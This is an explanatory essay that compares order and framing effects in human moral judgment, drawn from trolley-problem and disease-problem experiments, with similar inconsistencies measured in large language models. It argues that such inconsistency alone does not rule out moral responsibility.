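# Human Framing and Order Effects as a Standard for Judging AI Moral Inconsistency

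## The question and the ideas it depends on

People sometimes reach opposite moral verdicts on the same case because of something irrelevant, such as how the case is worded or which case they read just before it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also change their verdicts for such reasons. Some researchers take this as a sign that the models cannot reason morally. The human evidence complicates that inference, because people whose verdicts shift in the same way still count as moral judges, and others still hold them responsible for what they do.

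### Two trolley cases and a change of labels

The usual human example comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you throw a railroad switch, which turns it onto a side-track where it kills one person. In Push, there is no side-track, and you can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path. His weight stops the boxcar, but the collision kills him. Either act kills one person and saves five. Yet Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that many people see nothing wrong with throwing the switch, while most think it is not okay to push the man.

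A person who reads Switch first will probably approve of throwing the switch, but she would be much more likely to condemn it if she had first read Push and condemned that. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, tested fifty people on a version with three workers in danger and three intermediate cases between Switch and Push. About seven in ten approved of diverting the train when Switch came first, and about seven in ten disapproved when it came last, after Push and the intermediate cases. The average rating of Push was the same in both orders.

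Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave language models dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. In one, the car can continue and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside the car. The models had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg relabelled the same outcomes "(A)" and "(B)", LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct, the most consistent of the four openly available models they compared, switched to the other outcome in 20% of the dilemmas. The least consistent, LLaMa2-7B-chat, switched in 53%, about the rate expected from tossing a coin. From this and similar tests, they concluded that such models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas.

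Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user asked one of four leading models from 2025 and 2026 for advice, giving one argument for an action and one against. Reversing the order of the two arguments changed the models' judgments in 13–22% of cases.

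### Changes that should not matter

A *framing effect* is a change in judgment caused by how someone describes a case or asks about it, when the morally relevant facts stay the same. People agree more readily with pulling the lever in Switch when they read that it saves the five than when they read that it kills the one, although both groups know that five will live and one will die. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, compares wording to an accent to explain why it should make no difference. If someone judges it wrong to turn the trolley, nobody thinks that telling the same story in a Scottish accent could make it right, so the verdict on one telling commits the judge to the same verdict on the other. The same goes for "save" and "kill". If the two verdicts differ, at least one is mistaken, even if we don't know which. This is a large part of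 why researchers look for inconsistency in ethics, where they have no agreed list of correct answers to check judgments against.

Oh and Demberg's new labels belong under framing, since "(A)" carries no information about who dies. The order of the arguments within a single case also belongs there, as in the conversations Tennant and colleagues ran. Another kind of framing effect is *yes-no bias*, a tendency to favour one answer word, which changes the decision when someone reverses the question. A judge with a strong bias towards "no" would answer "no" to both "Should she report him?" and "Should she keep quiet?", and so would recommend opposite actions.

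A *case-order effect* is a change in someone's judgment of one case caused by which other case they considered first. Reading Push first does not change the facts of Switch. As Mihailov (2023) puts it, an action that people usually accept can become unacceptable "without any changes to its relevant features". Push might, however, draw a reader's attention to a consideration she had overlooked, and a verdict that changed for that reason could be an improvement. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people who condemn Push may form a rough principle against killing the innocent and apply it to the next case. But readers who start with Push and readers who start with Switch have all seen both cases by the end. If reflection on the pair explained the shift, both groups should finish with the same view of how the cases compare. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise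 and Reflection*, by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, reports experiments in which they often did not.

An *option-order effect* is a change in the chosen answer caused by which option is listed first. The order of the options carries no information about the dilemma, so careful experimenters vary it when testing people or models.

A *situational factor* is a feature of the judge's surroundings or state, such as a smell of disinfectant in the room or tiredness, that has no bearing on the case. Models cannot smell or get tired, so the closest equivalent may be unrelated text in the conversation. Tennant and colleagues inserted irrelevant remarks, including talk about the weather, and found that the models' final judgments did not change.

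Treating similar cases differently is not inconsistent if the difference between them matters morally, and some differences may well matter. Someone who approves of Switch and condemns Push can appeal to the Doctrine of the Double Effect, the principle that it is worse to harm a person as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. *Omission bias* is a preference for harm that results from not acting over equal or smaller harm that results from acting, and whether it is a mistake is also open to dispute. Foot held that killing is so much worse than letting die that a surgeon may not kill one healthy man to save five patients with his organs. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replied with the case of a bystander who can throw the switch. He kills one person if he throws it and merely lets five die if he does not, yet Thomson thinks he may throw it. If she is right, killing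 one cannot always be worse than letting five die. Philosophers still disagree about such cases, but hardly anyone would defend the order of two paragraphs as a moral reason. As a working test, Schwitzgebel and Cushman call a factor biasing when they assume that philosophers would reject it as illegitimate on reflection.

### How a model answers, and how to count its changes

A language model receives a text, the *prompt*, and continues it. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software picks one. A setting called *temperature* controls how the software picks. At zero it takes the most probable piece, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. The same prompt can therefore yield "Case 1" on one run and "Case 2" on the next. Oh and Demberg set the temperature to 0.6, so some of the changes they counted might have occurred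 even with the same labels. Tennant and colleagues set it to zero. Because the output of commercial models can vary even at that setting, they also fixed the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices.

A model starts each new session without access to earlier questions or its own earlier answers, unless a person or the surrounding software puts them into the prompt. *Do language models have consistent moral views*, a small informal test, put each of ten dilemmas to three models three times, in separate sessions. A person asked the same question three times would remember having been asked before. To test whether seeing Push first changes a model's answer to Switch, a researcher has to put both cases in one conversation, so that the model's answer to Push becomes part of the prompt for Switch.

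Experimenters who study people must show the two versions of a case either to different people, in a *between-subjects* design, or to the same person, in a *within-subject* design. Wiegmann and colleagues compared one group's verdicts on Switch with another's, which shows that order affected the verdicts but cannot identify the individuals who would have answered differently. A within-subject design can identify them, but people may remember their first answer and repeat it to look consistent. Giving a model each version in a fresh session removes that risk.

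The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the verdict differs between two versions that should receive the same verdict. It has to be compared with the *noise floor*, which is how often a judge gives different verdicts when asked the identical question again. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen, 2026) estimated this self-consistency by running the same dilemmas three times, and also ran versions that changed the wording but kept the underlying conflict. A flip rate of 20% is weak evidence that wording affects the verdict if the noise floor is 18%, but much stronger evidence if it is 2%.

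### Responsiveness to reasons

Many philosophers hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she can respond to reasons. The influential account of Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, divides this *reasons-responsiveness* into *receptivity*, the capacity to recognise reasons, and *reactivity*, the capacity to act on them. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) illustrates receptivity with a concert ticket that you buy for $50. Had it cost $5 million, you would have seen that the price was a sufficient reason not to buy it, so you are receptive to at least one reason. But if you would have seen no problem with a price of $6 million, something is badly wrong, so Fischer and Ravizza require that the reasons a person can recognise form an understandable pattern. A man who stays in bed when he knows he ought to get up for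 work has recognised a reason without acting on it. He is still reactive if the same decision process would get him out of bed for an important interview, and on their account one such possible situation is enough. They require more for receptivity, though not perfection, since "Everyone makes some mistakes".

### Three standards of consistency

The most demanding standard, *perfect consistency*, requires that the verdict never change when only irrelevant features change. Oh and Demberg apply it when they say that a robust model would show 0% changed answers. Tennant and colleagues defend something close to it with an analogy from arithmetic. If a system calculates 3 + 1 as 4 but 1 + 3 as 5, we know it has a fault without inspecting how it reached those answers. By contrast, Demaree-Cotton observes that few epistemologists require perfect reliability for a belief to be justified, because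 most beliefs based on eyesight would fail that test.

Under the standard of *human-level consistency*, a judge may shift as much as people do on the same cases in comparable conditions, and no more. Applying this standard requires choosing which people to use for comparison. For the trolley cases, the choice matters less than one might expect, because the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested shifted about as much as other academics did.

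*The consistency its role demands* depends on what the judge is there to do, and may be more or less than people usually manage. We more readily tolerate a friend whose advice about a family quarrel wavers than a magistrate whose sentences depend on the order of the morning's cases. Thomson notes a similar difference between the trolley's driver, whom the company has made responsible for the safety of anyone the trolley might harm, and the bystander, a private person who happens to be there. She thinks both may turn the trolley, so the difference in role does not decide her case, though people do feel the difference.

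The same judge can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose people flip on 20% of some set of cases and a model flips on 10%. The model is less than perfectly consistent but does better than people. Whether it is consistent enough for its role depends on whether it is helping someone word an apology or ranking patients for a transplant.

### The parity argument

Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, argue that the way to ask whether an AI system could be morally responsible is to see how it fares on a standard account of human responsibility. The parity argument applies a similar thought to inconsistency. It leaves open whether any existing model is responsible for anything, and concerns only what follows from the inconsistency taken by itself:

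1. People's moral judgments change with order, wording and setting when nothing morally relevant has changed.
2. This failing does not by itself remove people's moral responsibility.
3. If a failing does not by itself remove responsibility in people, the same failing cannot by itself rule out responsibility in an AI system.
4. Language models show the same failing.
5. Therefore, this failing cannot by itself rule out moral responsibility in language models.

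## Experiments that change the order, wording or setting of human moral judgments

Psychologists and philosophers have been testing the first premise of the parity argument since the 1980s. They now have good evidence that order and wording change people's moral judgments, but most of the reported effects of setting have not been replicated in larger studies.

### Reversing the order of the cases

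Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people a series of life-and-death dilemmas and reversed the order for some participants. They found that order affected the answers when all the dilemmas were of one kind, but found no major effect in two series that mixed different dilemmas.

When Wiegmann and colleagues reexamined these figures, they noticed that all the shifts were in the same direction. One mixed series contained Switch and two medical cases, in which doctors could save five dying patients by killing a healthy person, either with a brain scan or by taking his organs. Participants rated their agreement with acting from −5 to +5. Throwing the switch averaged 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it came after the medical cases. Ratings of the medical cases barely changed. In a series of three trolley cases, order again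 affected ratings of Switch but not of pushing the man. But only about sixty people rated each series, and a pattern found afterwards in old data still needs a fresh test.

Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008) had found the same asymmetry using Switch and Push alone. Throwing the switch was acceptable to 94% of the people who read Switch first and 78% of those who read Push first. A little under half found it acceptable to push the man, whichever case they read first.

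Wiegmann and colleagues' own experiment, with fifty people and three intermediate cases, followed individuals through the sequence. Of the twenty people who started with Push and rejected it, seventeen also rejected Switch when they reached it. In a separate group who read Switch on its own, only three out of twenty rejected it. Of the seventeen people who started with Switch and approved of it, eleven disapproved by the time they reached Push. People were therefore much more likely to keep disapproving than to keep approving.

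The shift was also unusually large, since it reversed the majority's verdict on Switch. Wiegmann and colleagues attribute this to the intermediate cases, each of which differed so little from the one before that participants may have seen no obvious place to stop saying no. This is a guess, because they did not compare gradual sequences with abrupt ones.

The basic effect has replicated well. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, asked 162 people whether someone should act in Switch and in Push. Reading Push first lowered ratings of Switch by d = 0.60. (The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) Order had no detectable effect on ratings of Push. In a later experiment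 by the same team, reading Push first lowered ratings of Switch by almost a full point on a six-point scale.

With a much larger sample, Schwitzgebel and Cushman did find that order had some effect on ratings of Push. On a seven-point scale of moral badness, Push averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came after Switch. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift about three times as large.

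### Professional philosophers

Philosophers' judgments might be more stable, since some philosophers work with such cases professionally. Defenders of thought experiments have used this point to argue that unstable answers from untrained people are weak evidence about the judgments philosophers rely on. This argument is known as the *expertise defence*.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave the same cases to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. They counted how many people in each group rated Push and Switch as equally good or bad. People who see Push first tend to condemn both equally, while people who see Switch first often approve of it and then condemn Push.

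| Group | Rated the two cases equally, Switch first | Rated the two cases equally, Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophy PhDs with a specialisation or competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The differences between the groups could easily have arisen by chance. Philosophers also shifted about as much as the others on cases of moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree versus one who hits a girl. The same was true of cases that contrast acting with not acting, such as snatching a drowning person's life vest versus failing to offer him one's own.

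At the end of the questionnaire, participants said whether they accepted the principle behind the Doctrine of the Double Effect. Among philosophers, 62% of those who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had also varied the order of the moral luck cases. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to see a difference between the two cases, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite order. Non-philosophers' answers did not depend on the order. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel interprets this as a sign that philosophers are skilled at choosing principles to justify verdicts they reached for other reasons.

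That result did not replicate. In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the test with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. This time, 59% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who saw it second. But only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few to show that the first result was a fluke. The cases may also have affected principles in another way. Some participants read Drop, in which the agent opens a trapdoor under the victim, instead of Push. Philosophers who read Drop were more likely than those who read Push to say that it is better to harm someone face to face than impersonally (32% against 22%). Still, the evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is much weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts on cases.

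Order again shifted the verdicts. When Switch came first, 24% of participants rated Switch and Push equally, compared with 45% when Push came first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had designed the study to give expertise the best chance of reducing this effect. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest. They were less likely to rate the cases equally (39% against 54%), so reflection changed their judgments, but order affected them just as much.

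Familiarity with the cases did not reduce the effect either. About three-quarters of the philosophers knew trolley problems and the doctrine, and 40% said they had already had a stable opinion about them, but neither group shifted less than other philosophers. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share giving equal ratings went from 26% to 56%, compared with 42% to 52% among the remaining philosophers. This difference fell just short of statistical significance and was one of many comparisons, so it doesn't establish that ethicists are worse. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by the results. They still expect that someone like Thomson, who has written extensively on trolley cases, would not shift, but they could not find any level of expertise at which the effect shrank.

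### "Saved" and "killed"

The "save" and "kill" versions of Switch come from another experiment by Petrinovich and O'Neill. They reworded a set of dilemmas this way, gave each version to half their participants, and found that the wording strongly influenced what people chose.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only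 22% of this group chose the first programme.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman included close variants of the problem in their 2015 study. Among philosophers, 32% took the gamble when the options were about people saved and 79% when they were about people dying. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. As with the trolley cases, making people reflect did not reduce the effect, and philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects were no less susceptible to it.

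Some of these people may have been answering sensibly. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, because experts on the problem presumably know that the numbers are exact. They also gave each participant a second problem with the opposite wording, and the answers to it moved towards those that people typically give under the wording the participant had seen first. If people were reading each sentence in Mandel's way, the first problem should not have affected their answers to the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that there could be other ways to make sense of the answers.

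In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann later compared moral philosophers with laypeople on five framing effects. In one story, a shark is swimming towards five people. Carl can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman swimming between them. Participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. Another story was a version of Tversky and Kahneman's problem. With the five stories combined, the framing shifted both groups' judgments. The shift was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

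The disease problem produced the largest effect and was the only one of the five that clearly affected the philosophers. In the shark story, the choice between "saved" and "killed" made a significant difference only to laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann count this as a genuine advantage for the philosophers, but they think it does little to help defenders of expertise, because nobody could have predicted by reflection alone where the advantage would lie. They also acknowledge that this advantage would not have been significant if they had adjusted for testing five effects at once, although the laypeople's own shift seems to be real.

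One of the five effects seems not to exist. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) reported that philosophers and non-philosophers judge an action differently depending on whether they or somebody else performs it in the story, and that the two groups shift in opposite directions. Horvath and Wiegmann found no significant shift in either group, despite a large sample.

### Disgust and cleanliness

Some of the strangest reports concern situational factors. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust when they read a particular ordinary word. The participants then read about Dan, a student council representative who tries to choose discussion topics that interest both students and professors. According to *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an online review of this research, about a third of them judged Dan morally suspect if the story contained their word. One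 wrote that "it just seems like he's up to something".

Schnall, Benton and Harvey (2008) reported that cleanliness makes people more lenient. In one experiment, 40 people unscrambled sentences, and those whose sentences contained words about cleanliness then judged misdeeds less harshly. In another, 43 people watched a disgusting film clip, and those who washed their hands afterwards also judged less harshly. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014) repeated both experiments with the original materials and much larger groups, of 208 and 126 people. The effects were d = 0.60 and d = 0.85 in the original experiments, and within 0.01 of zero in the repeats.

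Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined the results of fifty published and unpublished experiments in which researchers made people feel disgust unrelated to the case they were judging. On average, the disgust made moral judgments slightly more severe (d = 0.11). But journals are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the effect disappeared (d = −0.01). The effect had looked strongest in experiments that used unpleasant tastes and smells. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) had eleven laboratories repeat one of these, in which people drank something bitter before judging, and found no reliable effect among more than 1,100 participants.

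Tobia, Chapman and Stich reported in 2013 that the smell of Lysol, a disinfectant, influenced philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's, but in the opposite direction. A single result that reverses between groups is weak evidence when larger replications of similar experiments find no effect. The laboratory evidence therefore better supports a parity argument based on order and wording than one that also relies on setting.

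### Why an earlier case affects a later one

The psychologist Joshua Greene attributes the order effect to emotion. On his view, the thought of pushing a man to his death causes immediate aversion, whereas Switch mostly prompts people to weigh harms against benefits. If people see Push first, the aversion lingers and makes throwing the switch seem worse. If they see Switch first, weighing lives does not suppress their aversion to Push enough to change their judgment of it.

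Wiegmann and colleagues also suggested that people look for a justification when they forbid something but not when they permit it. For example, we tell a child why she may not play with knives, but not why she may breathe. This would explain why people who first condemn Push then apply a principle against killing the innocent to Switch, while people who first permit Switch have no principle to apply to the next case.

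Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, focus instead on the causal structure of the cases. Throwing the switch separately saves the people on the main track and kills the person on the side-track. If the train broke down just after turning, the people on the main track would still be safe, so the death plays no part in saving them. A reader can therefore focus on either the rescue or the killing. In Push, the man's body stops the train, so a reader who traces how the push leads to the rescue has to consider his death. Wiegmann and Waldmann compare Switch to an ambiguous drawing of a fork. Most people see four prongs, but they see three if they have just looked at a similar drawing that clearly has three.

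On this theory, reading Push first draws attention to the path from the action to the death. Switch also has such a path, so the reader then notices it and judges the action more harshly. Reading Switch first draws attention to the path from the action to the rescue. Push has no path to the rescue that avoids the death, so reading Switch first does not change how the reader judges Push. The theory allows a shift only if people judge the two cases differently when they read each alone.

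Wiegmann and Waldmann devised a case that separates this theory from Greene's. Three people are standing on the track, and you can save them only by pushing them off it, after which the train continues and kills someone further along. If lingering aversion causes the order effect, people should judge this action more harshly after judging Push. If causal structure causes the effect, they should not, because anyone tracing the path from the action to the death must first pass the rescue. Mihailov and colleagues note that the order made no difference, but they caution against drawing a strong conclusion from one example.

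Their own experiments weaken the emotional explanation a little further. They replaced Push with a trapdoor that the agent opens by remote control, which people find less upsetting than a shove. Participants still distinguished more sharply between the two cases when Switch came first, but neither case's rating shifted significantly on its own. The larger study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman gives clearer evidence. The share of participants who rated their trapdoor case and Switch equally rose from 46% when Switch came first to 70% when it came second, an effect about as strong as the one with Push. So the order effect does not depend on physical contact, although dropping someone through a trapdoor still provokes emotion.

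The same data raise a difficulty for the causal theory. Dropping a man in front of the train has the same causal structure as pushing him, so under this theory, reading Switch first should not change how people judge dropping him. Yet participants rated dropping him half a point less bad when they read that case after Switch.

Mihailov and colleagues also removed the human victims. In one case of their teacup version, a toy train is about to smash five cups, and someone can divert it towards one cup. In the other, the counterpart of Push, someone can throw one cup to stop a toy truck. When they asked 311 people whether the person should do it, diverting the train seemed less acceptable after the throwing case, and throwing a cup seemed more acceptable after the diverting case. When they asked 333 others whether the action broke a household rule against breaking cups, order made no difference.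 They think the results favour the causal theory overall, but admit they cannot explain why each case affected the other. The evidence that order effects exist is much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of them.

### Whether the change could be rational

If reading Push teaches people something relevant to Switch, they may be right to change their minds. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that most experiments on order cannot rule this out. When people answer as they go along, those who see Switch first judge it with less information than those who have already seen Push. Horne and Livengood call a difference that arises this way an "updating effect", and say that it is not by itself a reason to think the judgments unreliable. They reserve "genuine ordering effect" for a difference that remains when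 people give their judgments after seeing all the cases.

The experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues is open to this objection. Their computer program did not let participants go back, so someone who changed her mind about Switch after thinking about Push could not correct her first answer.

Schwitzgebel replied that the objection is weaker against his experiments with Cushman. Their participants included experts, who were unlikely to learn anything from two familiar cases that would justify comparing them differently. The philosophers had also given their opinion of the Doctrine of the Double Effect after seeing every case, so a difference in those opinions by case order counts as a genuine ordering effect even by Horne and Livengood's definition. The first point seems right to me to the extent that the experts knew the cases, but the second relies on the 2012 result that failed to replicate.

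Horne and Livengood's other main argument is that order also affects perception, memory and testimony, so if sensitivity to order were enough to discredit a judgment, we could no longer trust what we see. Schwitzgebel agrees that this would be absurd, but says the problem depends on how large and how common the effects are. In his experiments with Cushman, order changed opinion by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, and they found some such effect in every type of case they tried. Horne and Livengood also doubt that an order effect matters to philosophy if it wears off after the experiment. Schwitzgebel considers its temporary nature part of the problem, because a philosopher whose view shifts one way today may find it shifting the other way next month.

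Rational updating cannot explain the effects of wording. In the disease problem, people who read only the "saved" version chose differently from people who read only the "die" version, and neither group had an earlier case to learn from. So even if some order effects are reasonable changes of mind, people's moral judgments still depend on things that should not matter.

The philosopher Regina Rini asked why order affected philosophers in the 2012 experiment who already knew the trolley cases, since they should have been able to remember their answers. Peter Singer, for example, has written for decades about whether we must help the distant poor as we would a drowning child. If you asked him, he would remember his answer, and the order of your questions would make no difference. Rini suggested that some of the philosophers in the experiment had never settled on an answer, or knew that their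 reactions varied. This would do little harm to philosophy as long as those philosophers were not building theories on their intuitions.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman had seen an early version of this criticism, which was one reason they asked the philosophers in 2015 about familiarity and stable opinions. Rini was not fully persuaded by the answers, since people may be reluctant to call their professional opinions unstable, and may not mean by "stable" what she does. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends ethicists more broadly. He argues that their expertise lies in considering a case in its theoretical context and alongside other relevant cases, so a questionnaire that leaves out that context gives them little chance to use it. Rini would prefer to test philosophers who rest their arguments on particular intuitions and believe those intuitions are reliable. She says the expertise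 defence would be in serious trouble if order changed their verdicts too.

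## How often one person's moral judgment changes

Most framing experiments use between-subjects designs, in which each person reads only one version of a case, so they cannot measure how many people would have answered differently if they had read the other version. Researchers need that number to compare people with language models, because they can give a model both versions and count how often its verdict changes.

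### What two group percentages leave open

In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 72% of the people who read about lives saved chose the programme with the certain outcome, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths. This gap of 50 points suggests that the wording would change the choice of at least 50% of people. The share would be higher if a few people did the reverse, gambling when they read about lives saved but not when they read about deaths, because each of them would cancel out one person who changes in the usual direction.

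The percentages do set limits, however. Suppose that a share *p* of people favour an option under the first wording and a share *q* under the second, and that the groups are alike, so that each share holds for everyone. Let *a* be the share who would favour the option under both wordings. Then *p* − *a* would favour it only under the first wording and *q* − *a* only under the second, so the share who would change is:

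(*p* − *a*) + (*q* − *a*) = *p* + *q* − 2*a*

The share who change is smallest when *a* is as large as possible. Since *a* cannot exceed either *p* or *q*, the minimum is |*p* − *q*|. The share is largest when *a* is as small as possible. If *p* and *q* add up to 100% or less, *a* can be zero, and the maximum is *p* + *q*. If they add up to more, at least *p* + *q* − 1 of the population must favour the option both times, and the maximum is 2 − *p* − *q*. The true share therefore lies between |*p* − *q*| and the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*.

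For the disease problem, the limits are 50% and 94%. Either of these two populations would produce the percentages that Tversky and Kahneman found:

| What people would choose | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| The certain outcome under both wordings | 22% | 0% |
| The certain outcome only when they read about lives saved | 50% | 72% |
| The certain outcome only when they read about deaths | 0% | 22% |
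| The gamble under both wordings | 28% | 6% |
| **Share who would change** | **50%** | **94%** |

The upper limit is far-fetched because it requires 22% of people to react to the wording in the opposite way from most others. But the group percentages cannot show whether the true figure is 50%, 55% or 70%.

Group percentages are even less informative when they are close together. In the experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 46% of the people who read Switch first found it acceptable to push the man, compared with 48% of those who read Push first. People's judgments were probably stable, but the same two percentages could arise if anywhere from 2% to 94% of people would have answered differently in the other order.

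### Whether framing makes moral judgments unreliable

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has used framing effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified even if the believer cannot infer them from anything else she believes. Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument from 2008, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, then they are not justified unless we can support them by inference from other beliefs.
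2. Wherever framing effects can sway our moral intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing effects can sway them in many situations.
4. We should be aware of this.
5. So in those situations, our moral intuitions need support from other beliefs before they are justified.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise but thinks the second is hasty. A framing effect may change the verdicts of only a few people, and a judgment that would change one time in a hundred is still reliable. Reliability depends on how likely a person would be to reach an inconsistent verdict if only the frame were different. Sinnott-Armstrong says that the effects are large enough to make intuitions unreliable, but Demaree-Cotton points out that he never calculates this probability.

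Demaree-Cotton tries to estimate how often order changes a person's moral judgment, starting with an experiment by Haidt and Baron (1996). In the experiment's scenario, Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda, and he knows that a third of the cars from that year break down at about 50,000 miles. Kathy asks him which year had the defect. He lies and says 1983, and she buys the car. Participants rated how immoral this was if the two were strangers, acquaintances or friends. When the version with strangers came first, 88% thought it was worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger. When the version with friends came first, only 66% thought so. Demaree-Cotton concludes that there is a 22% chance that the order determined a participant's judgment, and a 78% chance that the judgment would have been the same either way.

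She made the same calculation for other published experiments. On average, about 80% of judgments would stay the same if the frame changed, with individual experiments ranging from 60% to 96%. The lowest figure came from the trolley experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, which had only twenty-five people in each order. She left out results that showed no significant effect, which would have raised the average. She also left out the disease problem because it asks people to choose a programme rather than to judge what is morally right. Including it would have lowered the average.

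Sinnott-Armstrong does not commit to an exact threshold, but says that a belief is unjustified if the believer should think it has a 45% chance of being wrong. Demaree-Cotton is inclined to think that 80% reliability is enough for a belief to be justified until someone finds a reason to doubt it. If two frames always produced opposite verdicts, only half of the verdicts could be right. She suggests that critics may have wrongly assumed that this is also true when the frames only sometimes have these effects.

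McDonald, Graves and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, reject her calculation in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021). They object that the difference between two groups' judgments is not the probability that a frame determined a randomly chosen person's judgment. They add that her average hides differences between people and between kinds of moral judgment, and that she missed many published experiments.

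The first objection is correct. By the limits derived above, percentages of 88% and 66% in the car sale mean that between 22% and 46% of people would change their answer. Demaree-Cotton gets 22%, the lowest possible figure, by assuming that nobody who gave the less common answer under one order would have changed it under the other. If some people would have, fewer than 78% of the judgments would stay the same.

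But even the highest possible figure would not make the judgments about the car sale as unreliable as Sinnott-Armstrong's example requires. Someone who gives opposite verdicts on the same question under two frames is wrong under exactly one of them, so she will be wrong half the time if she is equally likely to meet either. If 46% of people would change their answer, the minimum average error rate is therefore only 23%. The actual rate could be higher, since people who never change may be consistently wrong, but framing experiments cannot detect that. In the disease problem, where up to 94% might change, the minimum would be between 25% and 47%, and only the far-fetched end of that range exceeds 45%.

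The dispute is also about how much unreliability is too much. McDonald and colleagues argue that this depends on the stakes, because moral mistakes can break up families and friendships. But Demaree-Cotton expects framing to matter less outside the laboratory. Experimenters tend to use strange dilemmas with no obvious answer, whereas rewording is unlikely to persuade many people that it is fine to torture a child. Research on other kinds of judgment has also found weaker framing effects when people have strong opinions or are personally involved.

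### The average effect of wording

McDonald and colleagues also carried out a *meta-analysis*, which statistically combines the results of many studies. They looked for experiments that described the same moral options either positively (for example, as lives saved) or negatively (as lives lost). They found 109 articles reporting 146 experiments with 49,564 participants.

In experiments that gave each wording to a different group of people, the average effect was d = 0.50, or half a standard deviation. If answers follow a bell curve and 50% of people approve of an action under one wording, an effect this size would mean about 69% approve under the other.

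This average is probably too high because, as in the research on disgust, weak results often go unpublished. Results vary more among small experiments than among large ones, so some small experiments should find unusually weak effects and others unusually strong ones, but few of the published ones found weak effects. Unusually many results also barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, which can happen when journals select such results or when researchers adjust their analyses until they pass it.

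McDonald and colleagues corrected for this with a method called *trim and fill*, which adds imaginary experiments until the weak results balance the strong ones. It added 93, and the average effect fell to d = 0.22, which is still well above zero. If 50% of people approved under one wording, about 59% would approve under the other. The 0.22 is also an estimate, because the correction depends on an assumption about what the missing experiments would have found.

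The average also depends heavily on one scenario. Of roughly 240 results, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from variations on it, such as a different catastrophe or a different number of lives. These two sets had almost the same average effect (0.54 and 0.53). The variations and the few results unrelated to the disease problem together averaged 0.46, so the unrelated ones must have shown weaker effects. Demaree-Cotton excluded the disease problem, so she and McDonald and colleagues were largely measuring different things.

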